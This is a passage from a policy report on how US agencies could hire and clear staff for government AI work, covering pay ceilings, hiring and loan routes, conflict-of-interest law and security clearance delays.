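Under 10 U.S.C. 4092, certain Defense Department research offices can hire scientists and engineers outside the civil-service rules. Most of these recruits can earn about as much as senior-level specialists elsewhere in government. For five posts at DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, the ceiling is 150% of level I, or $379,650 in 2026. Congress also let the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a predecessor of the Chief Digital and AI Office, fill a few posts this way, but without DARPA's higher ceiling.

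The department can also appoint up to 2,500 "highly qualified experts" under 5 U.S.C. 9903 for up to five years, with a possible sixth. Their total pay can reach the vice president's salary. This may be the department's most useful power for a large AI effort, because the pay limit is fairly high and it covers far more people than the DARPA posts. Mahmood wants Congress to let other agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each on similar terms.

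The Cyber Excepted Service, under 10 U.S.C. 1599f, covers civilians who support US Cyber Command and related work. It has its own graded scale, and the department can add supplements for scarce skills in particular local markets. Much like special rates, these supplements could make an offer to a junior security engineer more competitive, but they leave the top of the scale close to the ordinary cap.

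Intelligence agencies can set higher rates for scientific and technical jobs under 50 U.S.C. 3049a. The NSA's director can pay up to level II for posts that carry out the agency's cyber mission, and up to the vice president's salary for as many as 100 individuals whom the director certifies by name. The director of national intelligence has a separate version of critical position pay for these agencies, under 50 U.S.C. 3024. The agencies publish little about how often they use these authorities. Congress often revises the defense and intelligence statutes in its annual defense bill, so their numbers are worth checking against the current code.

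The U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel* (2022) lets the Energy Department's under secretary for science appoint up to 60 scientific, engineering and professional staff without regard to the civil-service laws. Their salaries can reach level II, and another $25,000 a year can bring their total pay to $253,000. Sixty posts would be generous for an AI office, but they also have to serve the department's other research. The department has older excepted pay schedules for technical staff too, including one at its nuclear weapons agency. None of these limits applies to Livermore's scientists, who work for a contractor.

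CISA, another civilian candidate, is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which opened a separate pay system for cyber staff in 2021, with salaries as high as the vice president's. A bill would let the Commerce bureau that controls technology exports hire 25 outside experts at up to the same salary, but it would not cover CAISI, which is also in Commerce. Representative Jefferson Shreve introduced the bill in January 2026, and Congress.wiki's *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) records no progress since.

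Pay therefore differs less between agencies than the list of statutes suggests. The Defense Department and the NSA have an advantage in hiring a few senior people, because they can make generous offers without asking OPM. Pay for most staff is roughly the same at all the candidate agencies.

### Why agencies leave these powers unused

Kupor's explanation for the low use of critical pay is plausible but incomplete. He blames the old rules. Nobody had defined "rare" or "exceptional" circumstances, so agencies could not tell what would qualify. The new rule removes that problem. But OPM had already approved 65 posts in 2025, and agencies paid only 25 people under that authority. Although some of the other 40 posts may have been vacant for a while, agencies had evidently completed the paperwork for many posts and then not used the authority.

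Money is one likely reason. Special pay authorities come with no funds, and Kupor tells agencies to confirm with their budget offices that they can afford a salary before requesting it. A manager with a fixed budget can hire one specialist at $400,000 or two at $197,200, and a short-staffed office may well prefer two. CAISSI could not have used a higher pay ceiling this autumn anyway, because NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams on September 30, 2026, and none was hiring.

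The approval process is also still demanding. An agency that wants critical pay must explain why the post matters, describe its attempts to fill the post, and show why its other pay powers are not enough. To go above level I, it must also supply market data and its candidate's qualifications, and it can't make that candidate a firm offer at the higher salary until OPM decides. Agencies no longer send requests for larger recruitment incentives to OPM, but an authorized agency official must still approve each waiver, and OPM's *Recruitment Incentive Waiver Template* notes that a hiring committee may take waivers into account.

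Pay compression makes managers reluctant too. A cabinet secretary's official salary is $253,100, and Congress has kept the actual pay of many senior political appointees below the official rates. An engineer earning $400,000 would make far more than the secretary who signed the request. The engineer's immediate supervisor might earn $197,200, as might several longtime colleagues who do similar work. Technology companies are used to engineers earning more than their managers, but in a federal office this can cause resentment, and a manager who raises one salary may soon have other employees asking for the same.

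### What is left for A and C

The table compares each ceiling with the current salaries of Recruit A ($500,000) and Recruit C ($180,000). It leaves out A's stock, which would add about $1 million a year to A's loss in every row. For C, the GS figures assume grade 12 in San Francisco, which pays $111,896 to $145,468. The defense and intelligence ceilings come from applying the statutes described above to 2026 pay levels.

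| Pay authority | Highest yearly pay in 2026 | Posts allowed | Who approves | Gap for A | Gap for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | No fixed limit | Agency | $302,800 | $34,532 to $68,104 |
| Special rates | $197,200 | No fixed limit | OPM | $302,800 | Depends on the rate |
| GS salary with recruitment incentive | $253,100 | No fixed limit | Agency | $246,900 | None to $12,156, for two years |
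| Senior-level and scientific posts | $292,300 with bonuses | OPM allocates | OPM and agency | $207,700 | Too junior |
| Critical pay up to level I | $253,100 | 800 across government | OPM | $246,900 | Too junior |
| Critical pay above level I | $400,000 in the only program so far | Part of the 800 | OPM's director | $100,000 | Too junior |
| NIST pay bands | $197,200 | No fixed limit | NIST | $302,800 | None, if C qualifies for band IV |
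| Energy excepted posts | $253,000 with extra payments | 60 | Under secretary for science | $247,000 | Probably too junior |
| Defense highly qualified experts | $292,300 | 2,500 | Defense Department | $207,700 | Too junior |
| Top DARPA posts | $379,650 | 5 | DARPA's director | $120,350 | Too junior |
| NSA cyber posts | $228,000 | No fixed limit | NSA's director | $272,000 | Depends on the rate |
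| NSA named experts | $292,300 | 100 | NSA's director | $207,700 | Too junior |

Every ceiling in the table is higher than C's present salary, so C's problem is the grade. If NIST accepted a year of C's startup experience as equal to grade 12 work, it could hire C into band IV and match the $180,000. Otherwise C would probably start in band III, which seems to end at about $133,000 in Washington. A GS agency could start C at the top step of grade 12 and add an ordinary 25% recruitment incentive, bringing the total to $181,835 a year for up to four years. The agency would not need a waiver or OPM's approval, but its personnel office would have to be willing to offer both the top step and the incentive to a 24-year-old.

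The choice of agency makes little difference for A. A salary of $400,000 would replace a little over a quarter of what A earns now, and so far no AI post pays that much. A would also give up $4 million in unvested shares, equal to ten years' pay at that salary. Permission to keep company equity while in government would be worth more to A than the difference between any two salaries in the table.

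## Appointing people quickly, including on loan from AI companies

An agency that can pay recruits enough also needs to appoint them quickly, because good candidates take other jobs while they wait. A standard hire in the competitive service takes about 100 days, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis of a new federal program for hiring technologists.

### Where the time goes

OPM has long used an 80-day model of a standard hire, which gives a rough idea of where the time goes. The manager and the personnel office have ten days to confirm the need, decide how to assess applicants and write the job notice. The notice stays open for another ten. Personnel staff then have 16 days to assess and rank the applicants and send the manager a list of the best. Interviewing and choosing a candidate takes 15 days, and the offers and first background checks take another 15. The recruit then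 has 14 days to finish their old job and start work.

Any of these steps can take longer than planned, especially ranking if the people doing it don't know the field. The model also allows little time for a security clearance, which can add months.

### Direct hire

Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip ranking applicants, which could save at most 16 of the 80 days in OPM's model. The true saving is smaller, since personnel staff must still check that applicants meet the minimum requirements.

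An agency needs OPM's permission to use direct hire, but for AI jobs OPM has already given it to the whole government. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* lists a December 2023 authority for AI-related posts at grades 9 to 15, including computer scientists, computer engineers and information technology specialists. OPM issued it to support President Biden's AI order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, but the authority runs until the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. Other direct-hire authorities cover cybersecurity staff at grades 12 to 15 and biologists, chemists, physicists and data scientists at grades 11 to 15. A testing body could use direct hire for nearly every technical post in its plan.

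Direct hire can fill a permanent job, which is its main advantage over the temporary routes below. The agency must still give certain displaced federal employees a chance at the job, and the recruit normally serves a year of probation.

The NSA and the CIA already hire outside the competitive process, and the Defense and Energy Departments do so for their special scientific posts. But once NIST can use direct hire, it will probably be only a few weeks slower to hire than these agencies.

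### Temporary appointments and loans

Several other routes skip the competitive process. Most of the details below come from LawAI's comparison of these routes in its study of surge hiring. The last column matters most to someone like Recruit A.

| Route | Whom it can reach | Longest service | Can an outside employer keep paying them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A, critical need | Anyone | 30 days, renewable once | Only with special government employee status |
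| Schedule A, faculty | University and college faculty | 130 working days a year | Only with special government employee status |
| Schedule A, fellowships and exchanges | People who fit the program's terms | Four years | Generally not |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone | Two years full-time; no limit for irregular work | Yes, if they take no federal pay |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act loan | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers | Two years, renewable once | Yes |
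| Special government employee status | Appointees who serve for short periods | 130 days in a year | Yes |

Schedule A is a list of exceptions for jobs that OPM considers impractical to fill by competitive examination. The exception for critical needs is the quickest, and in an emergency an agency might appoint someone within days, but the 60 days of service it allows are barely enough to design and run a good evaluation. An exchange program with industry allows much longer service if the agency has time to set one up. OPM can add exceptions without going to Congress, so the administration could create one for AI testers fairly easily. Schedule A staff normally receive General Schedule pay, and the agency pays the whole cost.

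Under 5 U.S.C. 3109, an agency can appoint an expert or consultant from anywhere, including a frontier AI company. The appointee's federal pay can't exceed the top base rate of the General Schedule, about $163,000 in 2025, but an appointee who waives that pay may keep a company salary.

Regulations forbid agencies from appointing experts and consultants to do the work of regular employees or to cover staff shortages. CAISI's regular employees test AI models, so appointing an outside researcher to help them would break this rule unless the agency could define a separate task. Agencies have reason to be careful, since inspectors general look for misuse. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal year 2021, and its inspector general found that it had no documented process for recruiting them.

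The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets an organization lend an employee to an agency. The two sides negotiate who pays the salary. A university might cover all of it, either itself or with money from a foundation. The borrowed employee can lead a project but can't supervise federal staff, and must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days. A new lender has to be certified as eligible by an agency only once, and other agencies can rely on that certification.

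IPA loans are open to universities, nonprofits and federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run for a government sponsor. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research could lend an evaluator. For-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, can't take part. LawAI thinks OpenAI might conceivably qualify because its structure includes a nonprofit, but doubts that anyone can be sure. Independent researchers are also ineligible because they have no employer to lend them.

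An employer that lends staff can also end the loan at any time. One academic told LawAI that universities can be hard to persuade even in quiet periods, and an employer is likely to want its experts back in a crisis.

Congress has passed few laws that let agencies exchange staff with companies, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges*. One of them covers the Defense Department, whose exchange rule in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations) lets people on loan from a private organization keep its pay and benefits. The intelligence agencies also have an exchange program. NIST has no obvious equivalent, so the defense and intelligence candidates have an advantage in borrowing company staff.

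An agency can give an appointee the status of special government employee, but it still has to appoint them. Before the person starts, the agency must estimate in good faith that they will work no more than 130 days in the next 365. A person with this status may draw a company salary even for days on which the government also pays them. The status suits someone who helps for a few weeks, but not someone in a full-time job.

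### Three to six months

LawAI found that even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months. That is no faster than a standard competitive hire, which takes about 100 days.

The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, and there is little evidence for the longer one. It rests largely on an estimate by the Partnership for Public Service that an IPA loan takes three to six months from first paperwork to first day, and occasionally a year. The Partnership thinks Schedule A probably takes about as long, while LawAI's own comparison gives "weeks or months". Nobody seems to have published current figures for AI hires by route.

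Still, the estimate is believable, because these routes replace one kind of delay with others. An IPA loan needs an agreement that lawyers on both sides will sign. A consultant's appointment needs an internal review of whether the work is permissible. Every route still requires an ethics review, a background check and finding money in the budget. LawAI proposes appointing and clearing people in advance, then calling on them when necessary. That would help a great deal in an emergency, but much less in filling 100 permanent jobs.

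### Tech Force and War Force

The largest recent test of fast hiring is Tech Force, which OPM announced on December 15, 2025. The program recruits mostly early-career technologists for one or two years under Schedule A. OPM finds and assesses the candidates, and agencies hire and pay them. OPM wanted 1,000 people in the first cohort by September 2026. LawAI noted that this was ambitious, since the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge had hired about 250 people in a year.

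Applications closed on February 2, and OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April. By May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 by November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the program was "going really well", and a spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

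Six months after the announcement, a program backed by the White House had put only 60 people to work. Over the next five months about 440 more started, or around 20 a week. Once a program is running, the government can evidently process people about as fast as the development project would need, which is 19 a week for a full year.

But Tech Force had a much easier hiring task than the development project would. It spread its recruits among many agencies and looked for young software engineers and data specialists, who are plentiful. A single agency trying to hire hundreds of people who have trained frontier models could not count on that pace. The testing body needs to hire only two people a week, which looks manageable even with a slow start.

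The slow start came from delays in bringing candidates on board, not from a shortage of them. On June 2, Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies that they could immediately hire from 1,829 qualified technology candidates from Tech Force and other programs. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained that it took too long to bring candidates on board after the program had found them. Pete Waterman, who directs the program that checks the security of cloud services for federal use, wrote in August that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. (His agency then placed him on administrative leave for a time.) Veterans' preference can also apply to Schedule A jobs.

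Agencies also need money to hire, and a lack of it hurt an older program, the Presidential Management Fellows, in which OPM likewise chose finalists and left agencies to hire them. In the decade before the program ended in 2025, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job. LawAI suspects that the $8,000 fee agencies paid OPM for each hire discouraged them, and that the slow process led finalists to look elsewhere. A lead AI agency with its own budget and recruiters would avoid the worst of these problems.

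War Force is the Pentagon's branch of Tech Force. In the summer of 2026, the department began advertising for hundreds of "forward deployed engineers", who would serve for up to two years at grade 14, with pay starting at $125,776. Applications closed on July 17. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the department's civilian workforce shrank by nearly 11% between December 2024 and January 2026. The department lost more than 24,000 technical employees by the end of fiscal year 2025, although OPM defines "technical" broadly. A few hundred temporary engineers would replace a small part of that loss. The Pentagon has apparently not said how many it has hired.

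### The talent reserve

The reserve of outside AI experts in NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, is even harder to judge because no public count of its members has appeared, and it may not have any members yet.

LawAI had proposed something similar in November 2025. Under its plan, reservists would already hold clearances, train together regularly and serve short stints as special government employees, with job protection like that of military reservists. Possible host agencies included the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST. Such a reserve could quickly give a lead agency people it could never afford full-time. But as with the IPA loan, a company facing an AI emergency will want to keep its best people for its own work.

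The Army has tried a smaller version of this by commissioning technology executives as officers in a unit called Detachment 201. It added three in June 2026 (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). The unit can supply advice but is too small to supply staff.

### CAISSI's year of hiring

CAISSI seemed to be planning to grow at the start of 2026. In December 2025, when it was still called CAISI, it invited software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and cyber experts to register their interest, mentioning federal jobs, places for guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits. On February 3 it opened a careers page, and that month it advertised the frontier assessment job described earlier, at a level that the government-wide AI direct-hire authority covers.

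By September 30 none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring. NIST still mentioned only one way to join, a research associateship through the National Academies, which takes applications for the applied systems team twice a year. Hiring may have stopped earlier, since Trump had signed the order renaming AI on September 29 and the update may have changed only the wording.

NIST gave no reason. CAISI may have filled its posts, run out of money or been waiting to learn its place in the new arrangements. Direct hire was available throughout, so a lack of legal authority is unlikely to be the reason.

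### What conflict-of-interest law forbids

Conflicts of interest are a further difficulty in recruiting from AI companies. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, it is a crime for a federal employee to participate personally and substantially in a particular government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The same applies to the finances of certain others, including the employee's spouse, an outside employer, and any organization with which the employee is negotiating for a job.

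A "particular matter" can be a contract, an investigation, a test of one company's model, or a rule for a small, identifiable group of companies. A testing standard that applied only to the few frontier developers would probably count, so an employee with shares in one of them could not help write it.

An employee with a conflict has three ways to deal with it:

- **Recusal.** The employee stays out of the matter, and someone else does the work.
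- **Waiver.** The agency decides that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's judgment. Regulations already exempt very small holdings of publicly traded stock, generally up to $15,000 where a matter involves specific companies.
- **Divestiture.** The employee sells the shares.

Employees forced to sell assets can owe a large tax on years of gains. Under 26 U.S.C. 1043, they can postpone that tax if they get a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) before selling and put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. Special government employees don't qualify. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) lists the statute among the ethics laws for exchange staff.

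After the job ends, 18 U.S.C. 207 permanently bars someone who worked on a matter involving specific parties, such as an investigation of one developer, from representing anyone else before the government on that matter. They may still take a job with the developer. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after leaving. That ban covers people whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of Executive Schedule level II, or $197,220 in 2026, which is $20 above the General Schedule cap. An agency that used critical position pay to attract a researcher would therefore bring the researcher under the ban.

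Employers sometimes add their own restrictions. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advise staff that if they do significant work on a matter as a special government employee, they cannot work on the same matter when they return. That could prevent an academic who studies AI safety from doing part of their research.

### Recruit A's $4 million

If Recruit A resigned, they would forfeit the $4 million in unvested shares, which would remove the conflict those shares created. Recruit A would still have to sell any shares they already owned or stay out of matters that affected the company.

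A can't keep the $4 million by divesting, because A can't sell shares that have not vested. The company could let them vest early. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed severance payments that Boeing had made to executives before they took government jobs. But a company has little reason to give so much to someone who is leaving. A would owe income tax on the shares at once, and the tax relief for forced sales covers only later gains. Such a special payment would also normally bar A from matters involving the company for two years.

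A waiver looks unlikely because the agency would have to conclude that $4 million was too little to influence someone whose federal salary might be $200,000. As a special government employee, A could keep both the company salary and the stock, but could work only 130 days a year and would still have to recuse. That arrangement might work for an emergency, but not for leading a research team.

The best financial option for A would be to take leave from the company without resigning, as some Tech Force recruits can.

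### Staff on leave who keep their stock

Another law, 18 U.S.C. 209, once seemed to be an obstacle. It forbids anyone but the government to pay a federal employee for federal work, and both the payer and the employee can go to prison. OPM feared that shares vesting during government service would count as such pay, and called this an "existential challenge" for Tech Force because almost anyone it might recruit from a technology company has deferred pay.

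On March 3, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, issued the opinion OPM wanted. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concludes that an employee who takes unpaid leave from a company to work for the government may generally keep receiving shares the company awarded earlier. It considers a hypothetical Company A that awarded shares in December 2024, before anyone had discussed government service. The shares vested quarterly over three years, on the sole condition that the employee stayed with the company. The lawyers reasoned that such shares reward past work and encourage the employee to return, so they aren't payment for federal work.

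The permission comes with conditions. A company should make any discretionary award before it considers whom to nominate, because new awards during government service could break the law. People who leave for government should also get no better benefits than those who take comparable leave for other work.

On these terms, A could spend two years in government, receive about $2 million in stock during that time, and return to the other $2 million. But A may not qualify. The opinion deals with fairly junior staff on standard packages from a large, publicly traded company with a varied business, who work at grade 14 and don't make policy. It doesn't cover executives' more complicated packages or the stock of start-ups. A senior researcher at a company whose whole business is AI doesn't closely match that example. Neither do the recruits to War Force, if the Pentagon keeps its promise of access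 to "policymaking and national-scale impact", which *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) quotes from the announcement.

The argument for the arrangement is that employees earned the shares through work they did before joining the government, and that without this permission many of the people who know the technology best would stay away. About 30 companies had signed up as partners by early 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. OPM expects the permission to matter mainly for more than 100 managers from such companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). The younger recruits mostly have less stock to lose.

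The arrangement worries critics because those managers also have the most influence. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington told Nextgov/FCW that the arrangement raised "very serious concerns". Managers on leave expect to return to their company, which decides whether to take them back, FedScoop reported when the program began. Their shares vest only if they remain its employees. They might hesitate to do anything in government that would hurt the company.

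The legal remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, and the Justice Department's lawyers assumed, at OPM's request, that it would happen. Under OGE's guidance, someone who still holds a post at a company must stay out of any particular matter that they know will affect its finances, even if they own no stock in it.

How well a loan from an AI company works depends on the job. An engineer on leave from OpenAI who modernizes a veterans' benefits system will seldom have to recuse. At a testing body, the same engineer could not test OpenAI's models and probably could not help set standards for frontier developers. Even testing Anthropic's model could affect OpenAI's business, so the ethics office would have to decide whether the engineer could take part. Anthropic might also refuse to show an unreleased model to someone who was going back to a competitor, which it could do as long as testing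 is voluntary.

The development project's training specialists could avoid many decisions about particular companies, but they would learn how the government builds its models and then take that knowledge back to a supplier or a rival. Leave with continued vesting therefore works well for staffing general software projects but poorly for choosing or judging frontier models. For that work, an agency would do better to borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, and to ask recruits from the companies to resign and sell their shares, though Recruit A would probably refuse.

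## Getting security clearances, and how long they take

After an agency has chosen a recruit and agreed on a salary, it may still have to wait most of a year before it can show them anything classified. A first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, according to the latest figure from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. That figure covers only contractors' staff, and some official figures are far lower.

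### From sponsorship to continuous vetting

A candidate for a clearance, normally a US citizen, first needs a sponsor. Intelligence agencies make a conditional job offer and confirm it only after the recruit has passed every check, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

The recruit then fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, police record and drug use. Agency officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that this typically takes 3 to 10 days, plus 2 to 5 more if the recruit has to correct the form (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). DCSA began introducing a simpler form in April 2026 and plans to use it for all vetting by September 2027.

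Next, investigators check records and interview the recruit and the recruit's friends, neighbors and colleagues. A Top Secret clearance, access to compartments and a Q clearance all require the same level of investigation, so a Q investigation shouldn't take longer than the others. Secret and L clearances require a lighter one. DCSA carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. Czyz (2026), a GAO director, told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that the CIA and the NSA are among the agencies that can do their own.

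An official called an adjudicator then weighs the findings against 13 government-wide guidelines on matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, money and drugs. DCSA makes these decisions for the Defense Department and accounts for 85% of federal security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Most other agencies decide for their own staff.

For compartmented intelligence, officials responsible for the material must also agree that the person needs it, and the person signs a further secrecy agreement.

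Some jobs require a polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The NSA and the CIA require all their staff to take one, while the Defense and Energy Departments use it for certain sensitive posts. Examiners may ask about spying, sabotage and leaks, and about crime, drugs and false answers on the form.

The evidence for using polygraphs to screen employees is weak. In 2003 the National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people that included ten spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag nearly 1,600 innocent people. An agency trying to hire scarce researchers can't lose many of them to such errors, and even those who pass must first wait for a polygraph appointment.

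After clearing someone, the government keeps checking them through continuous vetting, which uses automated searches of criminal, financial and other records. This has replaced reinvestigations every five years or so. The Department of Homeland Security reviewed more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter, taking 13 days on average, and rated 92% of them low-risk, according to Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*. People who lose their clearance usually lose their job too, which gives employers a way to pressure cleared staff.

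| Step | Defense Department | Energy Department | NSA | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Hiring office | The department, often at a laboratory's request | NSA | NIST |
| Investigation | DCSA | Usually DCSA | NSA or DCSA | DCSA |
| Adjudication | DCSA | Energy Department | NSA | Commerce Department |
| Compartments | Defense intelligence officials | Energy's intelligence office | NSA | Usually needs an intelligence agency's approval |
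| Polygraph | Some posts | Some posts | All staff | Normally none |
| Continuous vetting | DCSA | Energy Department and DCSA | NSA, with shared intelligence systems | DCSA |

### From 57 days to 243

In spring 2026 the government announced that its investigations were the fastest in over a decade. By the end of March, DCSA was completing Top Secret investigations in an average of 57 days, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body responsible for reforming federal vetting. In September a DCSA official told an advisory committee that contractors' staff were waiting an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance.

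Both figures can be right, because the 57 days cover only the investigation, while the 243 run from the first paperwork to the final decision. The lower figure also includes military recruits and federal employees as well as contractors' staff, and it leaves out the slowest 10% of cases. Congress established that method in 2004, and the council has begun to replace it with an average of all cases.

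The council's next quarterly report can be used to reconcile the two figures, because it gives 90 days, not 57, for January to March under the old method. The council did not explain the change, but the 57-day figure probably covered only the end of the quarter.

| What the average covers | Days |
|---|---|
| Investigations of all personnel, fastest 90%, end of March 2026 | 57 |
| The same, for all of January to March | 90 |
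| The same quarter, with the slowest cases included | 108 |
| All cases, April to June | 82 |
| Contractors' staff only, all cases, latest figures | 97 |
| The same, plus 20 days to start the case and 126 to adjudicate it | 243 |

Adjudication adds by far the most time. For contractors' staff, it took 126 days, longer than the investigation. Difficult cases probably account for much of that time, because an adjudicator may have to request more information and give the person a chance to respond. A recruit with a simple history may therefore wait much less than the average.

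The 243-day figure doesn't show that clearances got slower during 2026. ClearanceJobs reported a contractor average of 227 days for the last quarter of 2025, but that figure left out the slowest tenth of cases. Including them always raises the average, so the wait could have become shorter even though the published number went up.

Contractors also seem to wait longer than the government's workforce as a whole. For January to March 2026, the council reported that the fastest 90% of all high-level cases took an average of 148 days from start to finish. ClearanceJobs points out in an article on the data that military recruits make up a large share of those cases and pull the average down. Many are 18 or 19, so investigators have few past jobs and addresses to check.

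GAO found that many of the older figures were wrong. Of 42 statistics on clearance times from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024, 36 (86%) were inaccurate. A third were off by 20% or more. Thirty of the errors came from one mistake at DCSA. The agency was supposed to exclude the 10% of cases that took longest overall, then average the time the rest took at each stage. But it also excluded the slowest 10% at each stage, so each average covered a different set of cases and made the process look faster than it was. For the General Services Administration, which runs federal buildings, this lowered the reported average time to start a case from 36 days to 28.

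DCSA made the mistake from 2020 to 2024, and it affected figures for 95% of all clearances. The agency has since corrected its method, so this error should not affect the 2026 figures. But half of the 12 statistics that the mistake did not affect were also inaccurate, by smaller amounts. Agencies also left out up to 15 days that recruits spent completing and correcting the form. A manager planning a start date should treat any published average as approximate.

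### The backlog

The improvement in early 2026 followed a large fall in DCSA's inventory of unfinished investigations, from about 259,000 cases in September 2024 to 101,000 in March 2026. Over roughly the same period, the average start-to-finish time for the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases rose from 183 days to 220, then fell to 148. The initial rise makes sense because old cases raise the average when they close, and clearing a backlog closes many of them.

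The inventory then stopped falling. DCSA had expected to stay near or below 100,000 cases through the summer, but by the end of June it had 121,000. A broader count in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. Continuous vetting caused part of the increase, because investigators have to follow up some alerts. Military recruitment and urgent requests from other agencies added more cases. Investigations were still getting faster in June, but the council warned that the larger inventory could slow them again.

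Delays to DCSA's new computer system are another reason for caution. The Defense Department expected to finish the system in 2019 and now aims for the end of fiscal year 2027. Czyz testified that by 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it will replace.

A lead AI agency would hardly add to the backlog. Even the development project's 1,000 recruits would make up less than 1% of the 121,000 cases. The president could probably have DCSA process the recruits first without much harm to anyone else, although agencies that adjudicate their own cases would need to find staff to keep up.

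### CISA's 250 recruits

CISA cut staff and then tried to rebuild. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees have left the agency since Trump took office. Early in 2026 the acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire 300 people. In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, promised to fill about 600 jobs.

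On September 9, Andersen said that about 250 people had passed CISA's screening and accepted jobs but were still waiting for clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). That was about two-fifths of the hires Mullin had promised and more than twice as many people as the testing body had.

In November CISA still had roughly 2,200 staff, short of the 2,800 Mullin had said it needed. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat who has criticized the cuts, said Mullin could not tell a House hearing how many employees were fully on board (Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026)). Mullin maintained that the agency had "not missed a mission".

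Clearances may not be the only cause of the slow recovery. Andersen did not say how long the 250 people had been waiting or what level of clearance they needed, and other staff may have left in the meantime. But CISA could not use these people even though it had already found them, which is usually the hard part of technical hiring.

Rehiring former employees would probably be quicker, because the new vetting rules normally require a full initial check only for people who have been away from government for more than five years. That would help CISA, but a new AI agency would have no former employees to rehire.

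### Starting before the final decision

Agencies can let many recruits start before their investigation is finished. In a preliminary determination, officials review the form, fingerprints and the most useful record checks, then decide whether the person can begin work. For high-risk jobs, this step took an average of 24 days in spring 2026. The council estimates that about 80% of new workers don't have to wait for a final decision, but only about half of agencies supplied data. The count also includes many low-risk jobs, so the share is probably smaller for Top Secret posts.

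Someone with permission to start work still needs a clearance to see classified information. The agency can grant an interim clearance, which gives access to some classified information but usually not to compartmented intelligence or the most sensitive nuclear weapons information. DCSA doesn't publish how many contractor employees get an interim clearance or how long it takes.

Investigators may discover a serious problem after someone with an interim clearance has already had months of access. This matters more for an AI development project than for most government work, because withdrawing a clearance doesn't recover a stolen copy of a model's weights. The agency could reduce the risk by letting people with interim clearances work on training software and evaluations without giving them access to the weights.

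Unclassified work involves less risk and suits CAISI best. A new evaluator could spend months testing commercial models for cyber or biological abilities before needing any classified information. Livermore also does a good deal of unclassified research. The NSA has much less room for unclassified work because it requires every employee to have a TS/SCI clearance.

Even at CAISSI, staff without clearances could not do all of the work. Some of what the government knows about foreign weapons programs is classified, so an uncleared biologist might not know which of a model's answers would help a real adversary most. The June order also classifies the process of measuring models' cyberattack abilities. CAISSI would need some cleared evaluators from the start, and they would have to guide the others without revealing classified information.

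### Reusing a clearance

Under a policy called reciprocity, one agency accepts a clearance that another has already granted. When it works, it is the fastest remedy for clearance delays. Transfers within the Defense Department take up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

Across the rest of the government, nobody knows how well reciprocity works. GAO has urged the director of national intelligence to improve the data on clearance transfers and the computer systems agencies use to make them. In a 2024 survey, 22 of 31 agencies complained of poor-quality and incomplete information, MeriTalk reported. The intelligence agencies warn applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the agencies' own clearance process. They may still ask for a polygraph, though they can reuse a background investigation from the past seven years.

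Continuous vetting has created a new obstacle to changing jobs. At the September committee meeting, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions. Some of these employees were still doing classified work in their old ones.

Reciprocity can also spread a mistake, because the second agency relies on the first one's judgment. A larger limitation is that few frontier researchers have a clearance to transfer. Reciprocity would help a lead agency bring in scientists from Livermore or security engineers from defense contractors, but not most people at AI companies.

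### AI-assisted checks

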